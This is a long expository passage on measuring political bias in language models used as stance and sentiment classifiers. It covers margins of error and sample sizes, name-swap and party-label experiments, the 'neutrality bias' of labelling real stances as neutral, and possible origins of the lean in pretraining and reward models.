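Suppose a model labels 30 of 100 neutral texts about politician A "favor" and 20 "against." The lean is 30 − 20 = +10 points. The variance is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49, which gives a 95% margin of error of 13.7 points, so the true lean could be anywhere from about −4 to +24 points.

Comparing two politicians takes more texts, because both leans are uncertain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the standard formula for two independent samples, which adds the two uncertainties:

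margin of the difference = 1.96 × √(variance_A / n_A + variance_B / n_B)

If the same model labels 20 of 100 neutral texts about politician B "favor" and 30 "against," its leans toward the two politicians differ by 20 points. The margin of error for that difference is 19.4 points, so even a difference this large is barely distinguishable from chance.

The next table gives the number of neutral texts needed for each of two politicians, assuming that the model mislabels the same share of texts for both and that its errors are not very one-sided. The numbers in the last column are larger than those in the second because, if the true difference and the margin were both 10 points, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time. The larger numbers raise that chance to 80%.

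| Neutral texts mislabelled | For a margin of ±10 points | For a margin of ±5 points | To detect a 10-point difference 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 1,537 | 785 |
| 20% | 154 | 615 | 314 |
| 10% | 77 | 308 | 157 |

Detecting a difference takes fewer texts when the model is more accurate, because its errors vary less. Halving the difference quadruples the number of texts needed. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) bases a measure of bias on this relationship. A classifier counts as more biased if it takes fewer samples to detect a gap between groups.

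Existing datasets mostly fall short of these numbers. If a model mislabelled half of SemEval's 78 neutral test tweets about Clinton and half of the 260 about Trump, the margin of error for the difference between the two would be about 18 points. A prompted model needs no training data, so researchers could also use the neutral Clinton tweets from the training set. That would bring her total to 256 and the margin down to 12 points, which is enough to detect a large preference but not a moderate one. *PolitiSky24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 candidates, with expert labels for the stance of 446 users of the social network Bluesky toward Trump and Harris, but only the users who took neither side could be used for this measurement.

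The same shortage occurs outside stance detection. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) considered a system that links pronouns to people and is 5% more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. To call it biased with 95% confidence, researchers would have needed a dataset 3.8 times as large as the largest then available. The news study by Zhang, Mao and Cambria also shows the effect of sample size. Gemini's score of 0.12 toward the left on 1,136 immigration articles was statistically significant, but GPT's larger score of 0.20 toward the right on 251 abortion articles was not.

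The usual formulas understate uncertainty in small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, 95% intervals for a model's accuracy on 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors, the interval shrinks to zero width, as if the result were certain. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which avoid both problems. For the lean, this means estimating the probabilities of all three answers together, for example with a Dirichlet distribution. Bowyer and colleagues also warn that answers to questions sharing a passage of text are not independent. Tweets about the same debate or scandal are similar, so 400 of them may carry only as much information as a much smaller number of unrelated tweets.

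Collecting more texts reduces chance error, but it doesn't remove differences between the texts about one politician and those about another. If the neutral tweets about one are mostly cheerful notices of rallies and those about the other are mostly reports of court cases, a model that reacts to tone will lean differently toward the two.

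## Changing only the politician's name

In a name-swap test, researchers change only the politician named in a sentence and check whether the model's label changes. This avoids the differences between tweets about different politicians. If a model labels "X answered questions about the budget on Tuesday" neutral for one politician and hostile for another, the rest of the wording can't explain the difference.

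Using the same sentences also reduces chance error. Suppose a model labels 30 of 150 neutral sentences "against" for politician A and 42 "against" for politician B, and never answers "favor." The leans are −20 and −28 points, a difference of 8 points. With a separate set of 150 sentences for each politician, the margin of error for that difference would be 9.6 points. Now suppose both politicians appear in the same 150 sentences, and the 30 that the model read as hostile to A are among the 42 it read as hostile to B. Only 12 sentences, or 8%, changed label, and the margin depends only on those changes:

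margin = 1.96 × √[(0.08 − 0.08²) / 150] = 4.3 points

The difference of 8 points now clearly exceeds chance.

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports name swaps with a kind of sentiment model that predates today's chatbots. When only the name changed, a sentence's highest and lowest scores were 0.36 to 0.42 apart on average.

### 450 sentences and 1,319 politicians

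Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, ran a much larger test on language models. They had the models classify the sentiment toward a named person in a sentence as positive, neutral or negative. This task is close to stance detection but not identical, since a report that a politician's coalition has collapsed may reflect badly on the politician even if the writer takes no side. Elbouanani and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their conclusions hold for stance detection.

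The sentences came from MAD-TSC, a collection of European news sentences with human sentiment labels. Elbouanani and colleagues chose 150 positive, 150 neutral and 150 negative sentences, and wrote a male and a female version of each. So that other names would fit, they rejected sentences that mentioned an event, role or relationship specific to the original person. For example, they dropped one about Angela Merkel's coalition talks with the German Social Democrats, because a foreign politician could not hold such talks. They also dropped one that called Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF. They kept one about non-European countries protesting "under Dominique Strauss-Kahn," which named no office or event.

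Some of the accepted sentences don't suit every name. In one, a man recommends that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties," which becomes absurd if Joe Biden replaces Mussolini. Another is about José Manuel Barroso damaging the EU's reputation by deciding to meet a dictator, which makes little sense for a politician from outside the EU. In such cases, a label may change because the new claim is implausible rather than because the model is biased for or against the person.

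The 1,319 politicians were among those that news articles mention most often. Elbouanani and colleagues balanced the list across countries and eight political groups: seven from far left to far right, and one for "big tent" parties that fit none of the seven. They could not balance it by gender, and men make up 75% of the list and 90% of the far-right group.

They tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4o-mini, Aya-Expanse-32B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Qwen (7B and 72B). Each model did the task in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Putting every name into every sentence gave 593,550 predictions per model per language, or about 25 million in total.

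One of the nine labelled examples in the prompt could have affected the results. In it, two election candidates will try to win over voters who backed Marine Le Pen's ideas, and the label for Le Pen is "negative." A negative label for a far-right politician therefore came before every answer. Elbouanani and colleagues found similar overall patterns when they changed the format of the answers, but they compared only the F1 scores of prompts with and without examples.

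### The inconsistency measure

A model that ignores the name gives a sentence the same label for all 1,319 politicians. Elbouanani and colleagues measure departures from this with entropy, which is zero when all the labels agree and highest when they are spread evenly. For sentence i, let p₊, p₀ and p₋ be the shares of names for which the model answers positive, neutral and negative:

Hᵢ = −(p₊ log p₊ + p₀ log p₀ + p₋ log p₋)

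The inconsistency of a model in one language is the average over the m sentences:

IC = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_m) / m

Suppose researchers put 1,000 names into one neutral sentence, and the model answers "neutral" for 800 of them, "negative" for 150 and "positive" for 50. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is

H = 0.80 × 0.322 + 0.15 × 2.737 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.88

The maximum entropy for three labels is 1.58. If the model gave a second sentence the same label for every name, that sentence's entropy would be zero and the average for the two sentences would be 0.44.

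Like RStd, this measure doesn't show which way a model leans. The result would still be 0.88 with 150 positive answers and 50 negative ones. It would also be 0.88 if the 150 negative answers were spread evenly over left-wing and right-wing politicians, though the model would then be sensitive to names but not to politics. A model that called a neutral sentence "negative" for every name would score zero, even though every answer was wrong.

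### Which names raised or lowered the score

To find the direction of the bias, Elbouanani and colleagues averaged the sentiment of the answers for each politician and compared it with the overall mean. Their scores fit a scale of +1 for a positive answer, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. In all six languages, politicians of the left, center-left and center tended to score above the mean, and those of the right and far right below it.

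Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, scored +0.12 and John F. Kennedy scored +0.13. Donald Trump scored −0.23, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Adolf Hitler −0.81. A score of −0.23 means that Trump's name had the same net effect as moving 23% of the sentences one step down, from positive to neutral or from neutral to negative. The highest score the paper lists is only +0.14, so unpopular names lowered the score much more than popular ones raised it.

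A few notorious names don't explain the difference between the groups. Elbouanani and colleagues compared the groups with Mann-Whitney tests, which use the politicians' rank order, so Hitler's extreme score counts only as last place. Most models significantly favored the left over the far right in most languages (p < 0.01). Mistral-7B did not do so in Arabic or Chinese, nor did Qwen-7B in Arabic. Both models were also less accurate in Arabic than in English, and random mistakes can hide a lean. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper's p-values for English and Chinese are identical, so one set is probably a copying error.

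Part of the pattern is a preference for mainstream politicians over those at the extremes. In the same tests, Llama 3-70B rated far-left politicians in English significantly below left and center-left ones, and about level with center-right ones. Mistral-7B rated center-right politicians significantly above far-left ones in English, French and Spanish.

The differences between political groups were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, but Aya-Expanse-32B, the only one of the seven models built specifically for multilingual use, showed clear differences in the last three as well. The larger models, Qwen-72B and Llama 3-70B, favored some groups over others more strongly than Qwen-7B and Llama 3-8B did, and Qwen-72B's labels agreed more closely across languages than Qwen-7B's. Larger models also tended to be more accurate, so choosing a model by its accuracy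 can mean choosing one with a stronger lean.

The paper and its appendices don't give results for the 150 neutral sentences alone, so readers can't tell whether Trump's low score means that the models read hostility into neutral sentences about him, called favorable sentences neutral, or both. The experiment produced 197,850 predictions on neutral sentences for each model in each language, so an analysis of the same data could settle this. A politician's average score on those sentences, before subtracting the mean, would be the lean defined in the previous section.

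### Invented names

A politician's name also reveals gender and often nationality, and a model might react to those instead of to politics. As a control, Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a counterpart of the same gender, birth year and country for each politician, then repeated the experiment with these counterparts.

The differences between political groups largely disappeared. The most favored invented name, Talita Ribeiro, scored +0.04, and the least favored, Vladimir Antonov and János Sárközi, scored −0.06. Inconsistency fell, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Most of the original pattern must therefore come from the models' associations with the real politicians.

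A smaller demographic effect remained. Female names averaged +0.03 and male names −0.01, and the models rated Russian and other non-Western names lower. Because women are more common in the left-wing group than in the far-right one, gender accounts for some of the gap. But even if one group had been all women and the other all men, gender would have produced a gap of only 0.04.

Some invented names may also have had political associations. The surname of János Sárközi resembles the original Hungarian form of Nicolas Sarkozy's, and Reginald Tyndall, another low scorer, shares a surname with John Tyndall, the founder of the far-right British National Party. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that they should have checked for politically charged names.

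The control also suggests that replacing real names with invented ones before asking for a label could reduce the bias. CEA-List's *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary from the team's institute, reports that this halves the bias without affecting performance, but it doesn't specify how the bias was measured. If the measure is the inconsistency score, the remaining half may not be political, because that score also counts label changes unrelated to party.

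However, replacing names can remove information a reader needs. The tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican lineup is against Trump only because Trump was in the same lineup. The model could not infer this if either man's name were replaced with an invented one.

A name can also be evidence of the writer's attitude. Most people who write about Hitler disapprove of him, so a model that guesses "negative" when a real sentence is ambiguous will often be right. Guessing from the name could not help in the experiment, because every name went into every sentence and the correct label stayed the same. The small gain in accuracy from invented names therefore doesn't show that using them would improve labels on ordinary text.

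Removing the name of a person or group from a sentence may make models less accurate at judging its political leaning. In *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?* (2026), Maab, Hassan and Haider took 3,700 sentences from US news media and replaced the main person or group in each with a pronoun or a vague description. They then asked four models whether each sentence leaned left, right or center. Three of the four were less accurate with both kinds of replacement. With pronouns, for example, Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 48.9%. Qwen-7B improved, but its accuracy on the original sentences was only 33.1%.

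Maab and colleagues also counted how often Qwen-14B's answers changed. One or both replacements changed its left, right or center label for 24.7% of the sentences, but changed its judgment of whether the sentence was biased for only 4.4%. The second figure is limited evidence that this judgment doesn't depend on the name, because the model's precision and recall imply that it called about 92% of the original sentences biased, and a model that gives nearly every sentence the same label will rarely change it.

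Removing the names may not hide which politician a post refers to. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) replaced the names of three Spanish party leaders, their parties and their campaign hashtags with placeholders in 7,299 posts from X, then attributed each post to different leaders. A post that speaks for the government still fits only the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. A simple keyword rule flagged 46% of the posts as implausible for at least one leader, and missed many others. The researchers kept other politicians' names because replacing them would have made many posts meaningless, especially those about corruption.

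### Changing the party or the country

A party label can have the same effect as a name. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." They presented each one without a party and then as a statement by the Greens, the center-left SPÖ, the center-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3-70B and LLaMA 3.1-70B classified each statement's position on immigration as positive, negative or neutral/unclear.

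The published coefficients from their regression imply these probabilities for a typical statement:

| Party named | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 77% | 8% |
| Greens | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| SPÖ | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| ÖVP | 10% | 78% | 12% |
| FPÖ | 1% | 40% | 59% |

The models would thus probably call a statement positive when it was labeled as coming from the Greens, and negative when it was labeled as coming from the FPÖ, even if they would usually call it neutral. The effects were smaller when averaged over all the statements, many of which have a clear position. The Green label raised the share of positive answers by 13.9 percentage points, and the FPÖ label raised the share of negative answers by 17.2 points.

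Human coders showed a similar tendency in an earlier experiment with the same statements, but only for the Greens and the FPÖ. The Green label raised the coders' probability of giving a positive answer by 22 points, compared with about 46 points for the models in the equivalent calculation. Replacing human coders with these models would therefore have increased the bias.

These results come closer to neutral text than those of Elbouanani and colleagues, but they come from changing the speaker rather than the target. Knowing that a vague promise comes from an anti-immigration party helps a reader guess what it means. Using that knowledge is an error if the coding rules require the label to reflect only the words of the statement.

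In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They asked models to vote for or against each motion, first with no party named and then with each party as its sponsor. Support fell most consistently when the sponsor was a right-wing or far-right party, and GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in all three countries. There were exceptions, such as Mistral-7B, whose support fell for motions from nearly every Norwegian party. But a vote expresses the model's own opinion, so these results don't show that it would misread a motion's text. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were also old by 2026.

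Newer models still respond to the names of countries. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models, most from 2025 or 2026, invented accounts of war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the victim. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity and argue for each side. Another model scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the two countries, on a scale from 0 to 15. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, less evenly than fictional countries or pairs like France and Germany. The gap ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

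Abboud and colleagues also reworded the first sentence of the prompt without swapping the countries. This alone changed the answers substantially, and swapping the countries added another 1.24 points. A name-swap test of stance labels needs a similar baseline, because a model that changes its label after a trivial rewording will also change some labels when the name changes, even if it has no preference between the politicians.

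## Real stances labelled as neutral, and what newer models get wrong

A model can also make the opposite mistake and label a text that expresses a stance as neutral. Kotte calls the tendency to do this "neutrality bias". It appeared on the legalization of abortion, the same target on which ChatGPT had reportedly labelled neutral tweets as supportive.

### Missing opposition to abortion

Kotte tested three small open models, Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 280 tweets. Of these, 189 oppose legalizing abortion (67.5%), 46 favor it (16.4%) and 45 do neither (16.1%). The total and the label counts match those of SemEval's abortion test set.

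Each model labelled the tweets under four prompts. The plain prompt asks for exactly one label from the allowed set. The safety prompt adds that the model is a responsible assistant committed to safety, fairness and avoiding harm. The depersonalized prompt describes the model as a text-classification function and forbids opinions and explanations. The chain-of-thought prompt lets the model reason briefly before it gives the label. These are the percentages of tweets that the models labelled "against":

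| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Safety | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Depersonalized | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |
| **Human labels** | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

All twelve results are too low by 13.6 to 42.5 points. With the plain prompt, Zephyr labelled only 78 tweets "against," so it missed at least 111 of the 189 opposing tweets. Mistral and Qwen each labelled 123 "against," so each missed at least 66.

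No prompt helped all three models much. Compared with the plain prompt, chain-of-thought added 28 "against" labels for Mistral and 5 for Zephyr, but removed 9 for Qwen. The safety prompt increased the shortfall for Zephyr and Mistral and reduced it slightly for Qwen. Kotte gives no confidence intervals and advises caution about the smaller differences. For example, Zephyr's results with the plain and depersonalized prompts differ by a single tweet.

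The prompts asked for the author's stance "toward abortion," whereas SemEval's target is the legalization of abortion. This difference is unlikely to explain the missing "against" labels. Some people disapprove of abortion but want it to be legal, so the broader wording should, if anything, have produced more of those labels.

The models may have been cautious about assigning any stance, or they may have leaned toward legalization. A generally cautious model would also miss support, so its share of "favor" labels would probably fall below the true 16.4%. If the model leaned toward legalization, that share would hold steady or rise. Kotte reports that labels moved from "against" toward "none" but doesn't give the share of either "favor" or "none," so we can't use the shares to tell the two explanations apart. The overall scores don't settle it either. If Mistral's macro-F1 of 0.650 with the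 plain prompt averages all three labels, its share of "favor" could be anywhere from about 8% to 48%. Recall for the 46 favorable tweets would be a better test than the share, because opposing tweets mislabelled "favor" could hide missed support.

Labelling neutral tweets as support and labelling opposing tweets as neutral both make opinion look less opposed than it is. Of the 235 tweets that take a side, 80% oppose legalization. If a model labelled all 45 neutral tweets "favor" and made no other mistake, that figure would fall to 67.5%. If a model gave 78 "against" labels, as Zephyr did, and the correct number of "favor" labels, the figure would be 63%.

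Labelling neutral tweets as support leaves the share of all tweets labelled "against" at 67.5%, while Zephyr's error of labelling real stances as neutral cuts it to 27.9%. The lean is calculated only from neutral texts, so it can't measure this neutrality bias. Researchers therefore also need the recall for "favor" and "against" on each target.

Mislabelled neutral tweets alone could not explain ChatGPT's low score on these tweets in 2023. Kotte's result suggests that ChatGPT may also have called many of the opposing tweets neutral, as Kotte's three models did.

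### Texts that never name the target

A stance is easy to miss when the author doesn't name the target. *MSME* (2025) gives the example of a post complaining about someone with three homes and a book deal who rants about the rich. The target was Bernie Sanders and the correct label was "against," but the model answered "none" on the grounds that the post didn't mention him.

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, examined how such difficulties affect the labels of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They rated texts from SemEval and VAST from 0 to 4 on each of seven difficulties:

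- the text doesn't name the target
- it is mainly about something else
- it expresses the stance indirectly
- it requires background knowledge
- it depends on missing context
- its correct label is open to dispute
- its tone doesn't match its stance

Their index combines the average and the highest of the seven ratings:

SICI = 0.65 × (average / 4) + 0.35 × (highest / 4)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and a single severe difficulty raises it considerably. A text rated 4 on one difficulty and 0 on the other six scores 0.44. GPT-4o-mini rated the texts. Two other models gave largely similar ratings on a sample of 200 texts, but no human checked the ratings. The index only weakly predicts whether a model will label a particular text correctly (correlation −0.24), but it does show a change in the kind of error.

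GPT-4o-mini overused "against" on easier SemEval tweets. On the hardest ones it shifted to "none," which made up 54.5% of its answers for tweets with difficulty scores between 0.7 and 0.8, and 75.0% for those above 0.8. GPT-4o scored better overall and overused "against" less, but it answered "none" for 84.3% of the tweets between 0.7 and 0.8. The hardest SemEval tweets included 87 that opposed the target, and 68 of these were labelled "none." The percentages may not be exact, because Niu and Zhang report 1,249 SemEval tweets but list difficulty ranges that contain at least 1,667.

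Labelling seemingly unrelated texts "none" can be wrong in one dataset and right in another. Niu and Zhang examined the texts rated highest both for not naming the target and for being about something else. In SemEval, the model labelled 85.8% of these texts "none," but only 50.2% had that human label. In VAST, the figures were 95.5% and 96.6%. Because of VAST's randomly paired topics, "none" is nearly always right there when a comment seems unrelated, so a model with a strong neutrality bias can do well.

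Asking a model to review its own labels can increase neutrality bias. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) reports that a review step mainly changed stance labels to neutral. On a COVID-19 dataset in which 80.5% of the texts are neutral, the review raised the score for the neutral label by 15.9 points and lowered the scores for both stances. On the more balanced SemEval data, it also lowered F1 for the stance labels.

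### Models of 2026 on Chinese conversations

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested four general-purpose models from 2026 as a comparison for Jev, a model specialized in choosing among fixed options. They used the 3,006 test items of VAST and 2,584 test items from a set of Chinese conversations. The prompt defined "neutral" broadly, as covering texts that express no discernible stance, are unrelated to the target, merely give information or are too ambiguous. These are the F1 scores for each label:

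| Model | VAST: against | VAST: favor | VAST: neutral | Chinese: against | Chinese: favor | Chinese: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.25 | 73.95 | 82.05 | 79.49 | 82.70 | 58.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.35 | 70.26 | 77.91 | 75.78 | 77.50 | 63.99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.15 | 66.83 | 81.00 | 54.60 | 51.18 | 64.89 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.88 | 65.52 | 81.97 | 55.59 | 42.45 | 61.42 |

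On VAST, all four models did best on the "neutral" label. On the conversations, DeepSeek and Qwen still did best on it, but GPT-5.6 and Claude did worst on it.

The conversations come from the social network Weibo. In *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection*, Ding, He and colleagues (2025) had experts read each conversation and choose one or two targets for it. Annotators then labelled the latest message, using "neutral" both for messages that take no side and for irrelevant ones. But because the experts chose targets to fit each discussion, a neutral message is less likely to be obviously off topic than a VAST comment with a random topic. In one example, someone asks why a couple would have a baby with a chromosomal abnormality, and a user replies that some parents love their children regardless. The target was disgust at such babies, and the annotators labelled the reply neutral.

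Ding and colleagues had tested GPT-3.5 on the same 2,584 items. Its F1 was 28.04 for "favor," 38.89 for "against" and 53.84 for "neutral." GPT-5.6 scored about 55 points higher on "favor" and 41 points higher on "against," but only 5 points higher on "neutral." The prompts differed, since Ding and colleagues asked for a label for every message in the conversation, but this is unlikely to explain such uneven gains.

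GPT-5.6 made 655 errors on the conversations. It confused "favor" with "against" only 35 times, and the other 620 errors all involved "neutral." Li and colleagues count the errors for each pair of labels without separating the two directions. Their figures therefore don't show directly how often GPT-5.6 gave a neutral message a stance and how often it called a real stance neutral. But the F1 scores make it possible to set limits, because

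F1 = 2C / (2C + E)

where C is the number of messages that the model correctly gave a label and E is the number of errors involving that label in either direction. For GPT-5.6 and "neutral," F1 is 0.5867 and E is 620, so C is 440. For DeepSeek, F1 is 0.6489 and E is 803, so C is 742. The test set must therefore contain at least 742 neutral messages, and GPT-5.6 gave a stance to at least 302 of them. That leaves at most 318 real stances that it called neutral. In relative terms, it read a stance into at least 41% of the neutral messages and missed at most 17% of the real stances in this way.

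DeepSeek had the opposite tendency, labelling at least 32% of real stances as neutral. By the same formula, GPT-5.6 correctly labelled 803 favorable and 686 opposing messages. It confused the two stances in another 35, so at least 1,524 messages express a stance. DeepSeek gave a stance, right or wrong, to only 1,039 of the messages that express one, so it labelled at least 485 as neutral. For Claude and Qwen, the published figures are compatible with either tendency.

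So not all recent models have a neutrality bias, and a researcher who replaced DeepSeek with GPT-5.6 could conclude that public opinion had become more polarized even though the texts were the same. Li and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning, so the test doesn't show how the models would do with it. They also gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 items at a time, Claude up to 25, and DeepSeek and Qwen only one, which may explain some of the difference between the models.

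The results also don't show whether any of the four models is biased toward one political target over another. Li and colleagues break down the conversation results by conversation length and by whether the target is a noun phrase or a claim, but they give no results for individual targets in either dataset. The keywords that Ding and colleagues used to find the conversations include electric vehicles, housing prices and COVID-19 vaccines, but no politicians. GPT-5.6 might read support into neutral messages about one target and opposition into those about another, or it might treat all targets alike.

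### Headlines, facts and rhetorical questions

Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026) report in *StanceEval 2026* that the models' most widespread failure in a 2026 competition on Arabic tweets was labelling neutral, informational or irrelevant posts "favor" or "against." These posts included news headlines, factual reports about government rules, and rhetorical questions that mentioned the target without revealing the author's attitude. They based this finding on the competing teams' own analyses and a reading of the outputs, not a systematic count.

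The scores suggest that the problem was large. The winning system for tweets about women driving combined the votes of six models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude. Its F1 was 0.899 averaged over "favor" and "against," but 0.665 averaged over all three labels, so its F1 for "none" was about 0.20 (3 × 0.6646 − 2 × 0.8994). That figure is imprecise because only 34 of the 352 tweets were labelled "none." A different system from the same team had an F1 of 0.73 for "none" on tweets about electric cars and a three-term school year.

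The competition encouraged this error by ranking systems on the standard SemEval score, which never gave credit for answering "none" but might reward a guess at a stance. Albalawi and colleagues conclude that systems tuned for the ranking became too ready to find a stance. The ranking method can't be the only reason for the low scores, because three language models that the organizers ran without tuning had F1 scores of only 0.14 to 0.26 for "none" on the topic of women driving. Those models, however, may have used the label too often rather than too rarely.

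The direction of the errors can depend on the topic. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) had models label English sentences on eight controversial topics as an argument for, an argument against or no argument. The most common error among the three best models (GPT-5.2, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and a version of Llama 3.3-70B further trained with DeepSeek R1) was labelling a sentence with no argument as an argument. On the death penalty, 43.2% of all their errors were neutral sentences labelled "against." The same error was the most common for abortion and for limits on gun access, at 32.3% each. For legalizing marijuana and for the minimum wage, the most common error was a neutral sentence labelled "for," at 33.0% and 30.3%.

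The abortion result reverses the error that Zhang and colleagues reported for ChatGPT, so reading neutral text as support for abortion isn't a fixed trait of language models. The size of the newer models' lean is unknown, because Pietroń and colleagues list only the most common error for each topic. They do give both directions for gpt-oss-120b on the death penalty, where it labelled two-thirds of the misread neutral sentences "against" and one-third "for."

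A sentence labelled "no argument" can still take a side, so some of these errors may be correct readings of the writer's stance. Pietroń and colleagues also suspect that a prompt about arguments leads a model to look for them.

Models mislabelled factual statements in both directions. One sentence said that the defects of death-penalty laws had changed little since the early 1970s, and a model labelled it "against," although the human label was neutral. Another cited a study in which students at schools without uniforms viewed themselves more positively. The annotators took it as an argument against uniforms, but gpt-oss-120b labelled it neutral. The three models made 2,030 errors of this second kind, where they treated evidence for a position as neutral information. About 1,222 of these were by gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.2 rarely made this error, but it read arguments into neutral sentences more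 often.

Sentences that contrast two ideas with words such as "but" or "although" led to about 6,900 errors, more than any other type that Pietroń and colleagues identified. In more than 4,300 of these, the model labelled a neutral sentence "for" or "against." Models also missed stances expressed through rhetorical questions, irony and implied criticism.

Errors are more common when a text has evidence for more than one label. In *B-CARE*, a separate model rated the evidence for each label from 0 to 3 without seeing the answer being checked. On average across four datasets and three models, the 20% of answers with the weakest evidence relative to the other labels contained 41% of the errors.

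Some apparent errors also reflect questionable human labels. Pietroń and colleagues had one annotator recheck all 442 abortion sentences on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels under one of their prompts. The annotator sided with the model on 87 sentences, about 20%, and judged it wrong on the other 355. The annotator considered 205 of the 442 sentences borderline.

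## Where the lean may come from

Stance bias has five possible causes inside the model: associations with the target's name, preferences added by later training, confusion of tone with stance, guesses about the author, and a general tendency to give certain answers. The bias may also come from outside the model, through the human labels or the choice of texts. These explanations predict different results on neutral text, but most of the evidence comes from models' political opinions or from texts that do express a stance.

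### Associations learned in pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. If most sentences about a politician in that text are hostile, the model may learn to associate the name with hostility wherever it appears. Changing only the name in a neutral sentence should then change the model's lean, and the lean should already be present at the end of pretraining.

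The name-swap results fit the prediction about names, because the differences between political groups largely disappeared when invented names replaced real ones. But the experiment didn't compare models before and after later training, so it can't show when they acquired the associations. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers attribute the effect of party labels to the contexts in which party names appear in pretraining text, but they didn't test this explanation.

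Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the public training data of three models, Pythia-12B, Falcon2-11B and OLMo 3-7B, and had two other models classify their political leaning. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55, depending on the dataset. The documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' own answers to 239 statements from European voting guides.

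This doesn't show that a model's positions come from its own training text. The positions in the four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well. The study also concerns models' opinions on policies, rather than how they label text about politicians. Counting the hostile and friendly sentences about Trump, Biden and Sanders in training text would test the explanation more directly.

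Even when a model clearly holds an opinion, that opinion could bias its reading of neutral text in either direction. Zhang and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT read its own support for legal abortion into neutral tweets. But a model might treat its position as the middle, so that neutral text seems to oppose what it supports.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, found some evidence that GPT-3.5 leans left and treats its own position as neutral when it classifies news. One of their two datasets contains 1,022 sets of three articles about the same event, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. GPT-3.5 labeled 60.5% of the left-leaning articles "center," but a smaller share of the right-leaning ones. It also labeled centrist articles right-leaning slightly more often than left-leaning. Both results fit this explanation, but the direction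 of the errors on centrist articles varied by topic, leaning right on some and left on others.

Newer models may also be less likely to recognize left-leaning text than right-leaning text. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier, a combination of Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, on 2,923 news articles with human labels. Its precision and recall imply that it called at least about a third of the left-leaning articles neutral, but at most a quarter of the right-leaning ones. The figures don't show whether it mislabeled neutral articles more often as left-leaning or as right-leaning. Left-leaning articles may also be harder to recognize, since Lin and colleagues found that the slanted sentences in them tended to come late.

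### Preferences added by later training

After pretraining, developers train the resulting base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They often use a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's choices to score answers. If this training adds the lean, a tuned model should lean more than its base version on the same neutral texts.

Studies of political opinions partly support this. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each model vote 100 times between Biden and Trump. The base version of Llama 3-70B chose Biden 85 times and the base version of Mixtral-8×7B chose him 47 times, while the tuned versions of both chose him every time. Qwen1.5-72B chose Biden every time in both versions. The models also wrote more positively about Biden's policies than about Trump's, and the gap was wider in the tuned versions. Potter and colleagues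 did not identify which training step was responsible.

Reward models also have political leanings. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used three open reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, although the right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes.

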